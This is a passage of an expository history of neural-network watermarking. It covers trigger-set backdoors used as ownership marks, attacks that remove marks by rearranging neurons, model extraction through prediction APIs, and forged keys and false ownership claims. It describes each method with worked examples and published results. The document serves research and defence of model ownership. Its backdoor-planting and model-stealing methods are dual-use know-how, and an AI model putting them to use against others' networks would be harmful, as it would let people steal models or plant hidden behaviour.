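The researchers called distillation a serious attack in theory but an unlikely one in practice, since the pirate needs data very similar to the original training data. That argument is reasonable for a network trained on rare data, but weaker when suitable data is easy to collect, as it is for ordinary photographs.

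They were more worried about access. Their detector has to read the weights (white-box verification), which the owner can't do if a pirate keeps a stolen network on a server and sells its answers. By the end of 2017, Erwan Le Merrer and two colleagues had responded with a black-box method that recognises a marked network by its answers to a trigger set of secret inputs. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe how the two methods could work together. The owner would query the suspect service for evidence, then ask the authorities to obtain the weights and look for the white-box mark.

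### Hiding the mark better

Uchida and colleagues had checked only by eye that the weights of a marked layer looked normal. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the mark does change the statistics of the weights. This happens because the penalty gets smaller as a sum moves away from zero but never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the sums outwards and the weights spread out. A longer mark spreads them more. An attacker can use this to tell that a layer carries a mark, estimate how many bits it has, and overwrite it with another of suitable length. Keeping the layer secret therefore protects the owner much less.

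Several groups proposed repairs, and media researchers took one from their own field. In *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) adapted Chen and Wornell's rounding method, which only has to move each sum to a nearby allowed value, rather than as far as possible from zero. The aim was to disturb the weights less and fit in more bits.

Wang and Kerschbaum's own repair, *RIGA* (2019), trains a second network to tell marked weights from unmarked ones, and trains the marked network to do its task, store the message and avoid detection by the second network. RIGA also replaces the table of random numbers with a small trained network that reads the bits. In the paper's tests, the marks were much harder to detect, and fine-tuning did not remove them without a large loss of accuracy.

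*DeepSigns* (2018) moved the mark from the weights to the network's activations, the values its neurons produce while processing an input. To read the mark, the owner runs a secret set of inputs through the network, averages the activations in one layer and multiplies the averages by a secret table, much as before. *DeepSigns* reported that the mark survived overwriting, and it also did so in the RIGA tests, in which Uchida's marks did badly. It performed best in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018), but that comparison was by the same group, which is some reason for caution.

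All of these tests changed the values of the weights and kept the layout of the network as it was.

### Rearranging the network

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues warned that someone might rebuild a network with a different layout that gave the same answers, and that the mark might then be impossible to find. They left the problem for later work, and this attack turned out to take less effort than any other.

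The simplest version only changes the order of filters. Averaging protects the mark when someone shuffles the marked layer's own filters. But each number in *w* belongs to a filter in the previous layer, and the order of those filters is also arbitrary. In the three-number example, suppose a pirate swaps the first and third filters of the previous layer and adjusts the marked layer to match. The network's answers don't change, but *w* is now (−0.040, −0.133, 0.398). The sums for bits 1 and 2 become −0.70 and 0.70, so the message 1 0 is read as 0 1. The whole mark is still there, but the key no longer lines up with it. Jitter had done much the same to audio marks in 1998.

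*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) describes a repair similar to the alignment signals in image watermarks. The owner prepares inputs to which each neuron responds in its own recognisable way. The detector uses these responses, with some error correction, to identify the neurons and put them back in order before it reads the mark.

Yan and colleagues went further and added neurons that make no difference to the answers. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, and the next layer multiplies the result by the neuron's outgoing weights. This leaves several ways to change the network for free:

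| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Why the answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a dead neuron | Anything | 0 | The next layer ignores it |
| Add a cancelling pair | Identical in both | 0.4 and −0.4 | The two contributions add up to nothing |
| Split a neuron in two | Both copy the original | 0.9 and −0.3 in place of 0.6 | The contributions add up to the original one |
| Rescale a neuron | Doubled | Halved | The product is the same (for the commonest type of neuron) |

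Dead neurons are easy to spot because of their zero weights, but cancelling and split neurons have weights that look ordinary. After adding them, the pirate rescales them and shuffles each layer so that their identical incoming weights no longer stand out. The attack requires no data, training or knowledge of the mark.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on nine published schemes, including Uchida's, RIGA and DeepSigns. In most cases the detector couldn't run because the added neurons had made the layer too large for the key. They therefore deleted the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes matched. For Uchida's scheme, adding fewer than 5% extra neurons still caused enough errors in the recovered mark for them to count it as removed. The network classified 91.55% of the test pictures correctly both before and after the attack.

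The mark could be recovered in only one situation, when the defender had the original marked network for comparison. An owner in a dispute would normally have it, but an owner who can line up the two networks neuron by neuron can also compare their weights directly. Two separately trained networks would not agree on thousands of weights, so a close match would be strong evidence of copying, and the mark would add little to it. The mark also added little in the case of the cropped photograph, which anyone could match to the original by looking.

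Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, argue that the damage can be reversed without the original network. Their program, CANON, feeds a set of test inputs through the suspect network and looks for neurons whose outputs are always proportional, as they are for the two halves of a split neuron and the members of a cancelling group. It merges these neurons and adds up their outgoing weights. This turns split neurons back into the original and leaves cancelling ones with a weight of zero, so they can be deleted. CANON then updates every later layer that used those outputs. In tests on several image-recognition networks, it restored every mark with no loss of accuracy, even after combined attacks.

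CANON looks like a good defense against the attack as Yan and colleagues published it. It may work less well against a pirate who trains the altered network a little further, since the outputs would then no longer be exactly in proportion. That extra training takes data and computing power. CANON also stops at layers that mix their inputs in certain ways, such as attention, the main component of today's language models. The tests used older designs without attention.

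### How media researchers judged the transfer

The subject grew even faster than media watermarking had in the 1990s. Six years after the first paper, *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covered more than 190 contributions on marks and fingerprints for networks, and still described the field as in its infancy.

Mauro Barni and Fernando Pérez-González, who had both worked on marks in media for about two decades, wrote *DNN Watermarking: Four Challenges and a Funeral* (2021) with Benedetta Tondi for the successor to the 1996 Cambridge workshop. Sun and colleagues describe it as an account of how marks in networks differ from marks in media, with a list of problems to solve. Barni's survey with Li and colleagues, from the same year, gives an idea of what these researchers thought was missing. Nobody knew how many bits a network could hold, or which error-correcting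 codes suited it. There was no large mark that could be read from a network's behaviour and would survive ordinary changes. There was also no theory. Media researchers could prove, as Chen and Wornell had, how much a mark could carry through a given amount of noise, but they weren't sure that the same type of model applied to networks.

Barni and Tondi were also less confident than Uchida's group that marks would survive fine-tuning. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022), which they co-wrote, reports that no existing method was very robust when someone retrained the network for another use. The 2017 tests don't really contradict this, since they used one small network and tiny images. The 2022 paper proposes choosing the marked weights before training, making them large enough to survive later changes, and keeping them fixed while the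 rest of the network learns around them. In Uchida's method, the mark and the task compete for the same weights throughout training.

The lack of common tests made such disagreements hard to settle. In 1999, Petitcolas and Anderson had asked for a shared benchmark for image marks. MPAI, a standards body founded by the former head of SDMI, Leonardo Chiariglione, has drawn up something similar for networks. Testers have to state which changes they applied and how strongly (random pruning of 25% of the weights, for example), how often the detector missed a mark or raised a false alarm, and how much computation it all took.

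New methods still appear, and some repeat old mistakes. In *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) add a faint sequence of numbers to the weights of a finished network, then fine-tune it to recover any lost accuracy. The sequence is very sensitive to its starting number and follows a simple rule. Each number is found by multiplying the previous one by 3.9 and then by 1 minus the previous one, so 0.5 leads to 0.975, then 0.095, then 0.335. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of handwritten digits, the mark was still detectable after fine-tuning, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

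To check a suspect network, the method subtracts the original weights from the network's weights and searches for the rule settings that best fit the difference. The owner already knows those settings, so the search doesn't strengthen the owner's claim, and it lets other people look for settings that happen to fit. Relying on the original weights is a bigger problem, because it probably leaves the method open to the subtraction attack that Craver's group described for pictures in 1996.

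## 2018 to 2026: marks in a network's behaviour, and networks copied through their answers

An owner has to read a network's weights to check for Uchida's mark. When a suspect network runs on someone else's server, the owner can't do that, so the evidence of copying has to come from the network's answers. *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) gives Amazon's price as 10 cents for 1,000 classifications, so 100 questions would cost a cent. Choosing the questions is harder, because two good networks give the same correct answers to ordinary pictures whether or not one is a copy of the other. The owner needs questions that only the marked network answers in a particular way.

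### Backdoors as evidence

Security researchers already knew that such questions could be a danger. Whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that makes it give a chosen wrong answer to a few secret inputs while working normally on most others. The network's spare weights let it memorise these exceptions without getting worse at its task. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed that owners plant a backdoor in their own networks and use it as a mark.

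For their trigger set, Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images and gave each a random label from the task's own classes, such as "automobile". They then trained the network on the triggers and the ordinary pictures together.

| Task | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with it | Triggers matched without the mark | Triggers matched with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
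| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The odds of an innocent match are easy to work out, because the owner drew the labels at random. Suppose there are ten classes and an unrelated network calls every abstract image a frog. About ten of the 100 labels will be "frog", so it will match about ten triggers. However else it answers, each label still agrees with probability 1/10, and the chance that at least *k* of them agree is

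P = C(100, *k*)·0.1ᵏ·0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ + … + C(100, 100)·0.1¹⁰⁰.

| Triggers that match | Chance for an unrelated network |
|---|---|
| 20 or more | 1 in 500 |
| 30 or more | 1 in 41 million |
| 40 or more | 1 in 340 trillion |
| 50 or more | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| All 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

A network that has lost half of its triggers is therefore still easy to identify.

Adi and colleagues tested how many triggers survive fine-tuning that uses as much data and as many rounds as the original training. Marks embedded from the start of training survived almost completely, even when the researchers replaced the last layer with random weights and retrained the whole network. Marks added to an already trained network were weaker, and on CIFAR-100 the same treatment removed most of one such mark. When the researchers embedded a second trigger set in a network marked from the start, the first set remained.

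They also fine-tuned marked networks on a different collection of pictures. The CIFAR-10 network kept 72% of its triggers and the CIFAR-100 network 62%, but the researchers had to restore the original last layer before testing the triggers. An owner who can only query a server can't do that, so a pirate who adapts a stolen network to a new set of classes may well escape detection.

### Proving the mark without giving it away

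Trigger sets share two problems with marks in pictures. A pirate who sees the trigger images in court can train the network to forget them. Bob, the impostor, can send 100 unusual images to Alice's network and claim that he planted its answers.

Adi and colleagues dealt with both problems by using a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Alice combines each image and each label with some random bits, computes a code from the result and publishes the codes. Nobody can work out an image from its code, and Alice can't later produce a different image that fits the code. If she puts the codes on a timestamped public list before any dispute, Bob's answers come too late to count.

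At the trial, the judge checks that the images and labels match the published codes, that the labels are wrong, and that the suspect network gives those same labels. Without the second check, Bob could commit in advance to 100 ordinary photographs with their correct labels, which any good network would also give.

This still reveals the triggers to the judge. Alice could embed several trigger sets and use one per dispute, but a network can hold only so many before its accuracy falls. Alternatively, she could use a zero-knowledge proof, like those for marks in pictures, to show that the network gives the committed answers without opening the commitments. The judge then can't check that the hidden labels are wrong, so Alice prepares extra triggers and opens a random half of them beforehand. If she had included one correct label, she would be caught half of the time, and the chance of 20 all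 going unnoticed is about one in a million. Adi and colleagues described how such a proof would work but left an efficient version for later research.

### Other kinds of trigger

Researchers at IBM published a similar method the same year. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted watermarking from multimedia and tested three kinds of trigger: an ordinary training picture with something added, such as a white square; a picture of an unrelated subject, such as a car shown to a network that classifies animals; and a picture with a fixed pattern of noise. They identified every marked network remotely, and the marks did not reduce accuracy on normal pictures. IBM patented the approach as *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (2021).

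Le Merrer and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the mark out of correct answers. A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each class, and a small, carefully chosen change can push a picture across the boundary between two of them. The owner makes a key of many pictures altered in this way, half of which the network gets wrong and half of which it still gets right. The owner then fine-tunes the network until it gets all of them right. This moves the boundary slightly around the pictures the network had got wrong, while the others keep the boundary from moving too far.

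Since these pictures lie so close to the boundary, Le Merrer and colleagues assumed that an unmarked network would get each one right with probability 1/2. They accepted a network as marked if it made fewer than 42 mistakes on 100 pictures, which an unmarked one would do about 4% of the time. That is a loose test for an accusation of theft. Requiring 80 correct answers would cut the odds to about one in two billion, but some marked networks would then fail after further training. When the researchers fine-tuned three marked networks on 1,000 new altered pictures, the networks got 18, 28 and 37 of the original 100 wrong on average, so only the first would pass the stricter test. All three networks read handwritten digits, a fairly easy task.

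Lukas, Jiang and colleagues checked such assumptions in *SoK* (2021) by testing many keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks. They set each threshold so that an unmarked network would exceed it about once in 20 tries. Where the threshold depended on a scheme's settings, the table gives the highest value.

| Triggers | Matches needed, CIFAR-10 | Matches needed, ImageNet |
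|---|---|---|
| Abstract images with random labels (Adi and colleagues) | 15% | 0.7% |
| Pictures with something added (IBM) | 7% | 0.2% |
| Pictures with added noise (IBM) | 49% | 2% |
| Altered pictures near the boundary (Le Merrer and colleagues) | 53% | 72% |

The first row agrees with the calculation for random labels. The noise triggers need far more matches on CIFAR-10, probably because they all have the same target label. An unmarked network that tends to assign noise to that class will match many of them, and using more triggers doesn't help. For the boundary pictures, the threshold on ImageNet is well above the 59 correct answers that Le Merrer and colleagues required. A network that has nothing to do with the owner's can also pass their test. Developers often train networks on altered pictures to make them harder to fool, and Lukas and colleagues point out that this can raise an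 unrelated network's score.

### Copying a network through its answers

All of these methods assume that the pirate has the owner's network itself, perhaps slightly changed. In model extraction, the pirate has only its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little this can take. Services run by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned a confidence value with each label, such as 0.93 for "spam". In logistic regression, one of the simplest models, the confidence is

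*c* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*.

Anyone who knows *c* can calculate *s*, so each answer gives an equation in the unknown weights. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 answers are enough to solve for them.

The researchers tested this on models they had trained in their own accounts. They obtained an exact equivalent of a handwritten-digit recognition model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML required a different method and took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. When the service gave only labels, extraction could take 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

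Large networks have too many weights for a pirate to solve for them exactly, so the pirate collects the network's answers and trains an approximate copy on them. VentureBeat noted in *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* that IBM's marks could not protect against this kind of copying. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, using a network small enough to write out in full.

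The network receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer yes if they add up to more than 1. As a mark, the owner also wants a yes whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in normal use. Let R(*z*) be *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The marked network calculates

*s* = R(*x*₁) + 2R(*x*₂) − R(*x*₂ + 2) + 1

and answers yes if *s* is positive. For ordinary inputs this equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, as it should. If *x*₂ is −1, it equals *x*₁, so the answer is yes. Jia and colleagues trained a copy on the network's answers to ordinary inputs and got

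*s* = 0.96R(*x*₁) + 1.08R(*x*₂) − 1.

| Input | Marked network | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.30, yes | 0.34, yes |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | −0.30, no | −0.28, no |
| 0.6 and −1 (trigger) | 0.60, yes | −0.42, no |

The copy does the task almost perfectly, but it was never trained on an answer that involved −1. Because the network handles triggers separately from ordinary inputs, an owner can add them without harming the network, and a copy can learn the task without them. In a small network that read handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues found that the triggers activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones.

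### Marks designed to pass to the copy

Jia and colleagues therefore tried to make the network use the same neurons for both. Suppose the owner wants it to read a 1 with a small white square as a 9. During training, an extra term in the objective rewards the network for representing these marked 1s much as it represents real 9s. A copy that learns to recognise 9s from the network's answers should then also read marked 1s as 9s. They called the result an entangled watermark.

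For each task, a marked network labelled its own training data, and a copy was trained on those labels. The table shows how much more often the copy gave the planted answer than an unmarked network did.

| Task | Ordinary triggers in the copy | Entangled triggers in the copy | Accuracy lost by the owner's network, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 |
| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
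| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 |
| Clothing, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 |

On average, 38% of the entangled triggers survived, compared with 6% of the ordinary ones, and accuracy fell by 0.81 percentage points. The method worked much better on digits than on the harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, even the owner's own network gave the planted answer to only 26% of the triggers. Jia and colleagues calculated that fewer than 100 queries would identify even the weakest copy with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the test would also wrongly flag one innocent network in 20.

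*DAWN* (2019), by Szyller and colleagues, marks a network's answers rather than the network itself. The server gives each customer a small proportion of wrong labels and keeps a record of them. If a customer trains a copy on the answers, the copy learns the wrong labels too, and they become its trigger set. If one answer in 200 is wrong, a customer who sends 50,000 pictures receives 250 triggers that nobody else has, so the mark also shows who made the copy. The server has to recognise a slightly altered version of an earlier picture and repeat its wrong answer, or a customer could spot the false labels by asking twice.

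According to figures collected by Li and colleagues, copies repeated 92% to 99% of the planted answers. In one test, the wrong labels also reduced the accuracy of a copied digit reader from 95% to 79%. But honest customers receive wrong answers too, which would be hard to justify for medical images, for example. The mark exists only on the server, so it is useless if someone steals the network itself.

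### Evidence without a mark

The owner of a network can also look for a fingerprint, a feature that the network already has. *Dataset Inference* (2021), by Maini and colleagues, uses the owner's knowledge of which examples the network was trained on, since networks tend to be more confident about these than about new ones. One way to gauge this confidence is to alter an example step by step until the network's answer changes, and measure how far the example had to move. If the suspect network is noticeably more confident about the owner's private training examples than about comparable examples the owner never used, what it learned probably comes from the owner's data.

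A copy trained on the owner's answers should show the same pattern. On four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method detected stolen networks or data with more than 99% confidence while revealing as few as 50 private examples. One version requires the suspect network's weights, and the other requires only the labels it outputs. The method does not reduce the network's accuracy, and owners can use it for networks that they released years ago.

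However, it depends on the training data being private. If two companies train on the same public pictures, each will mistake the other's network for a copy. The owner also can't tell from a positive result whether someone copied the network or obtained the data, honestly or otherwise, and trained a new one.

Other fingerprints also use the boundary between classes, as Le Merrer's method does, but leave the network unchanged. Sun and colleagues describe a search for altered pictures that fool a network and copies made from it, but not networks trained independently. The owner can test this only on available networks, and a very similar independent network could still match the fingerprint.

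### Eleven marks and 29 attacks

By 2021 researchers had published many marks for networks, each tested against a few attacks its designers had picked. Lukas and colleagues ran the first broad comparison. They implemented 11 schemes, including Uchida's, DeepSigns, the trigger sets described above, entangled watermarks and DAWN, and tried to remove each with 29 methods. Some methods altered the input pictures, some altered the weights, and others trained a new network on the old one's answers. An attack succeeded if the mark fell below its threshold and the resulting network lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

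Owners and attackers could each choose their best settings. No scheme survived every attack, although it took a combination of attacks to defeat them all. On CIFAR-10 the attacks cut the model's accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet they cut it by up to two points for most schemes and by three for entangled watermarks, which did best there.

The details show which claims held up:

- Uchida's mark withstood every published way of altering the weights, but failed against one that Lukas and colleagues designed specially for it.
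- Entangled watermarks survived when the attacker trained a copy from scratch. They did not survive when the attacker started from a network already trained on other pictures.
- DAWN's planted answers survived on CIFAR-10 until the attackers averaged the server's answers to several versions of each picture.
- Altering the pictures alone seldom removed a mark, although it often weakened one.

Copying was also faster than training. An ImageNet network took 100 hours to train on a single graphics processor and about 25 hours to copy, if the copy started from a network already trained on other pictures. The attacker needed at least 500,000 pictures but no labels, since the owner's network supplied those. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 pictures were enough.

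Some of the assumptions favour the attackers, who knew the network's design and the owner's marking scheme, had plenty of relevant pictures, and could take as long as they liked. But the thresholds favour the owners, because a mark counted as present even with a one in 20 chance of a false match. A court would presumably want a much lower chance of error, and more marks would then have failed. The tests covered only image classifiers, not the language models that owners later marked with trigger phrases.

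### After 2021

One response was to prove that a mark would survive instead of relying on tests. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes a mark that is guaranteed to remain as long as the total change to the weights stays below a certain size. The guarantee covers any attack within that limit, including those nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't protect against extraction, because the copy starts with its own weights.

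In *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) argued that trigger sets of abstract images are fragile because the images look nothing like normal pictures, so a network forgets them when it is fine-tuned on normal pictures. They instead made each trigger by combining two ordinary training pictures, for example by joining them together, and labelled it as a third class. They also switched off randomly chosen weights during training so that no small group of weights would hold the mark. They reported that all their marks could still be verified after fine-tuning and pruning, on four image collections and three network designs.

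That improves on the trigger sets of 2018, which Lukas and colleagues removed in several ways. It doesn't overturn their main result, that extraction is the most effective kind of attack against most marks, because Wen and colleagues consider pirates who have downloaded the network and then prune it, fine-tune it or add a mark of their own. Extraction may also be easier than the earlier experiments suggest. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) argues that research on model stealing has overstated some of the factors that decide whether a copy succeeds and understated others.

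## 2018 to 2026: counterfeit marks and false claims to own a network

A pirate who can't remove the owner's mark from a network can still falsely claim to have put a mark there. Craver's group showed this for pictures in 1996, and in 2023 Sun and colleagues still listed the attack, known as ambiguity, among the unsolved threats to network watermarks. It is even easier on networks, because most schemes don't require the claimant to produce an unmarked original.

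### Keys made after the fact

To read each bit, Uchida's detector multiplies a row of the key by the averaged weights *w*, adds the products, and checks the sign of the sum. Suppose Bob has downloaded Alice's network and wants the detector to read his own message from it. For each bit, he draws a row of random numbers and computes the sum. If the sum has the wrong sign, he reverses the sign of every number in the row, which also reverses the sign of the sum.

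In the earlier three-number example, the marked *w* was (0.398, −0.133, −0.040). Bob wants the message 0 1:

| | Random row | Sum | Row that Bob keeps | Sum | Bit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1, should be 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.62 | −2, −1, −1 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Bit 2, should be 1 | 1, −1, 2 | 0.45 | 1, −1, 2 | 0.45 | 1 |

For a 256-bit message, the forger reverses the signs of about half the rows in his key, and every bit then reads correctly. He hasn't changed the weights, so the network works as before and Alice's mark is still there. The odds of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ that supported her claim don't apply to a key made after seeing the weights.

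Alice's training pushed her sums away from zero, while many of Bob's lie close to it. A judge could insist on large sums, but Bob can throw away rows that give small ones. About one random row in 370 gives a sum more than three standard deviations from zero, so he needs about 95,000 draws to collect 256 of them, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. But he can't prove that he had the key before Alice released the network.

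Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged keys slightly differently. They froze the weights and trained the key until it produced the right message, which took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the network's training time. All the forged 256-bit messages could be read without errors, even after the network was fine-tuned for other tasks. The sums were distributed differently from the genuine ones, but a detector that checks only their signs can't detect the difference.

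Trigger sets can be forged too. A network gives some answer to every input, so Bob can send it strange pictures, keep those that get odd answers and present them as his secret trigger set. If a judge requires randomly drawn labels, Bob can draw the labels first and then alter the pictures to fit. Fan and colleagues did this by adding noise too faint to see, which took 100 seconds and no training data. The network gave the chosen label for every picture. After fine-tuning for CIFAR-100, 27.8% of the forged triggers still worked, compared with 25% of the genuine ones, so surviving fine-tuning doesn't distinguish genuine triggers from forged ones either.

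Bob can also train a second trigger set into the network. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Li, Wenger and colleagues did this with 5,000 of the original training images, on networks already marked by the methods of Adi's group and IBM. The added marks worked on 93% to 100% of their triggers in four tasks, and the networks lost at most three points of accuracy. Adi's group had argued that further training would wear away the newer mark first. Li and colleagues repeated that test and found the opposite. On three of the tasks, the newer mark still worked on about 82% of its triggers, compared with about 57% for the owner's mark.

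### Passports

Fan and colleagues argued that a forger can always succeed if the network works equally well whichever key the claimant presents, so they made its performance depend on the key. Their proof assumes that the claimant may submit any key, which a judge needn't allow.

Many networks multiply the output of each filter by a scale factor and add a shift, both learned in training. Fan's version computes these numbers instead of storing them, by running a secret pattern, the passport, through the weights of the previous layer and averaging the results. A wrong passport might give a filter a factor of −0.3 instead of 0.4, so the network subtracts what it should add. On CIFAR-10, random passports cut accuracy from about 90% to 10%, the same as guessing. The owner can also choose which factors are negative to encode a message in their signs.

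The owner can give the passport to customers, who then have to guard it and accept about 10% more computing time. The owner can instead show the passport only in a dispute, but this requires training the network to work with or without it, which more than doubles the training time.

Forgers who had all the training data did better than random guessers, reaching 84% on one network and 70% on another, compared with about 91% and 95% for the genuine passports. Li and colleagues objected that these results already showed someone could work out a usable passport, and that nothing tied a passport to its owner.

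Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, closed most of the gap. Ordinary training seldom changes the sign of a scale factor, so they attached a small extra network that takes a layer's factors and puts out new ones, which can cross zero more easily. They trained it on a tenth of the training pictures:

| Network and number of passport layers | Accuracy with the owner's passport | Accuracy with the forged one | Signs that differ |
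|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 5 | 88.9% | 88.2% | 80% |
| ResNet-18, 10 | 94.3% | 92.9% | 39% |
| ResNet-18, 18 | 94.8% | 92.1% | 47% |

The attack also worked with pictures that the owner had never used. It was less successful on a collection with 256 kinds of object, where accuracy fell from 55% to 48%. Chen and colleagues suggested hiding the positions of the passport layers with a secret key, but did not test this.

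### Marks tied to a hash or a signature

Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, applied to networks the repair that Craver's group had proposed for pictures. Alice's message has to be the hash of her key. Reversing the signs in one row of a key would therefore also change the message that Bob needs, so he can only try whole keys. The detector requires 226 of 256 bits to match, which a forged key does with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸. A network, unlike a photograph, has plenty of room for a mark that can meet such a strict threshold.

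The message also decides which weights carry it. The embedder repeats the message along the list of weights, keeps only the weights that line up with a 1, then does the same with the remaining weights. After four rounds, about one weight in 16 remains. Bob's message would select a mostly different set, so adding his mark does little damage to the owner's. When the researchers added a second mark at 1,000 times the usual strength, all of the owner's bits survived, while a mark of Uchida's type fell to 54% of bits correct, close to the 50% expected by chance.

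In the forging tests, trained keys matched 100% of the bits in Uchida's type of mark, while forgeries of the hashed mark matched about 49%. The 49% figure comes from only ten random attempts, so the mathematical bound is better evidence.

Yao and colleagues also argue that Bob gains nothing by adding his own mark, since Alice can produce a version with only her mark and he can't produce one with only his. Ratakonda's group had made much the same argument about pictures. Distillation weakens it. Uchida's group used distillation to train a copy that lacked the original's mark, and Bob can do the same, add his own mark and call the copy his original.

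A hash shows that a key is genuine but not who owns it. Li, Wenger and colleagues derive the mark from the owner's digital signature and embed it during the network's initial training, as a constraint on how the network classifies ordinary inputs. Adding another mark later imposes a conflicting constraint, which ruins the network's accuracy. In their experiments, relearning the task under the new constraint took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch.

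This resembles the signed marks that Adelsbach's group proposed for pictures, and it also needs someone to vouch that a public key belongs to a particular company. The mark has to go in at the start, so an owner can't add it to a finished network or easily give each customer a different one.

### False claims with an earlier date

If Alice's commitment is dated before she releases the network, it defeats any key that Bob makes afterwards, as it does for pictures. The date has to come from a timestamping service, a public blockchain or another source that both sides trust. The owner also has to get a date before any pirate does. Li and colleagues pointed out that under DAWN, which awards ownership to whoever registered a mark earliest, a pirate who registers before the owner wins.

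Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that a dishonest accuser can also get round the date. Bob trains his own network, registers a false trigger set, and waits for someone else to independently build a network for the same task.

Bob's triggers work because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes on carefully altered pictures. He alters each picture until his own network and several others he trained for the purpose all give the same wrong answer, and a network trained later will probably give it too. The low odds of a chance match with Adi's trigger sets don't protect an innocent company, because those odds hold only if the triggers have nothing to do with how unrelated networks behave.

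The researchers split CIFAR-10 in half and trained the accuser's network on one half and the suspect's network, which had a different design, on the other. They did the same with ten classes from ImageNet. Each false claim used 100 pictures, with no pixel changed by more than 16 levels. The table gives the percentage of triggers that the innocent network matched. The usual threshold lies halfway between the scores of unrelated networks and those of real copies in an honest test. The strict threshold is the lowest score of a real copy.

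| Method | CIFAR-10: usual / strict threshold | CIFAR-10: false claim | ImageNet: usual / strict threshold | ImageNet: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels (Adi and colleagues) | 29 / 48 | 94 | 24 / 32 | 73 |
| Entangled watermarks | 33 / 64 | 69 | 38 / 63 | 88 |
| DAWN | 39 / 76 | 69 | 43 / 82 | 88 |
| Triggers that look like ordinary pictures | 62 / 100 | 94 | 65 / 100 | 73 |
| A fingerprint made of altered pictures | 58 / 87 | 94 | 30 / 46 | 73 |

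Every false claim passed the usual threshold. The strict threshold stopped the claims against triggers that look like ordinary pictures, and the claim under DAWN on CIFAR-10, but a thief could score below a threshold that high by slightly changing a stolen network. Dataset inference, which uses a different score, also failed. Making the false triggers took less than 20 minutes once the accuser had trained the networks. An accuser whose own network was only 75% accurate could pass the usual thresholds on CIFAR-10.

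Liu and colleagues also made false claims against Amazon's Rekognition service, which recognises features of faces. It matched 68% of their triggers, above every method's threshold. This result is less striking than the others because the task had only two possible answers, and under one method unrelated networks matched 55% of an honest owner's triggers. The attack assumes that the accuser has data similar to the suspect's, so it may fail against networks trained on rare or private data.

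Fingerprints that compare two networks' outputs have a similar weakness. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered pictures until any competent network would recognise them with great confidence. Unrelated networks then gave nearly identical outputs and looked like copies. The researchers propose fixing a target string in advance and accepting a claim only if the suspect network's outputs encode it. They report that this stopped every false claim they tried. The method still relies on a trusted verifier to register and date each model, and they note that the law has no mature provisions for one.

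### Judges who run their own tests

A judge can expose the false triggers by training a few unrelated networks and trying the triggers on them. If those networks also look stolen, the judge rejects the claim. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who files many claims could learn enough about the judge's networks to evade the check, so the judge should limit claims or charge for them. The check also needs dated keys, because without them Bob can build triggers that fool the suspect's network but not the judge's.

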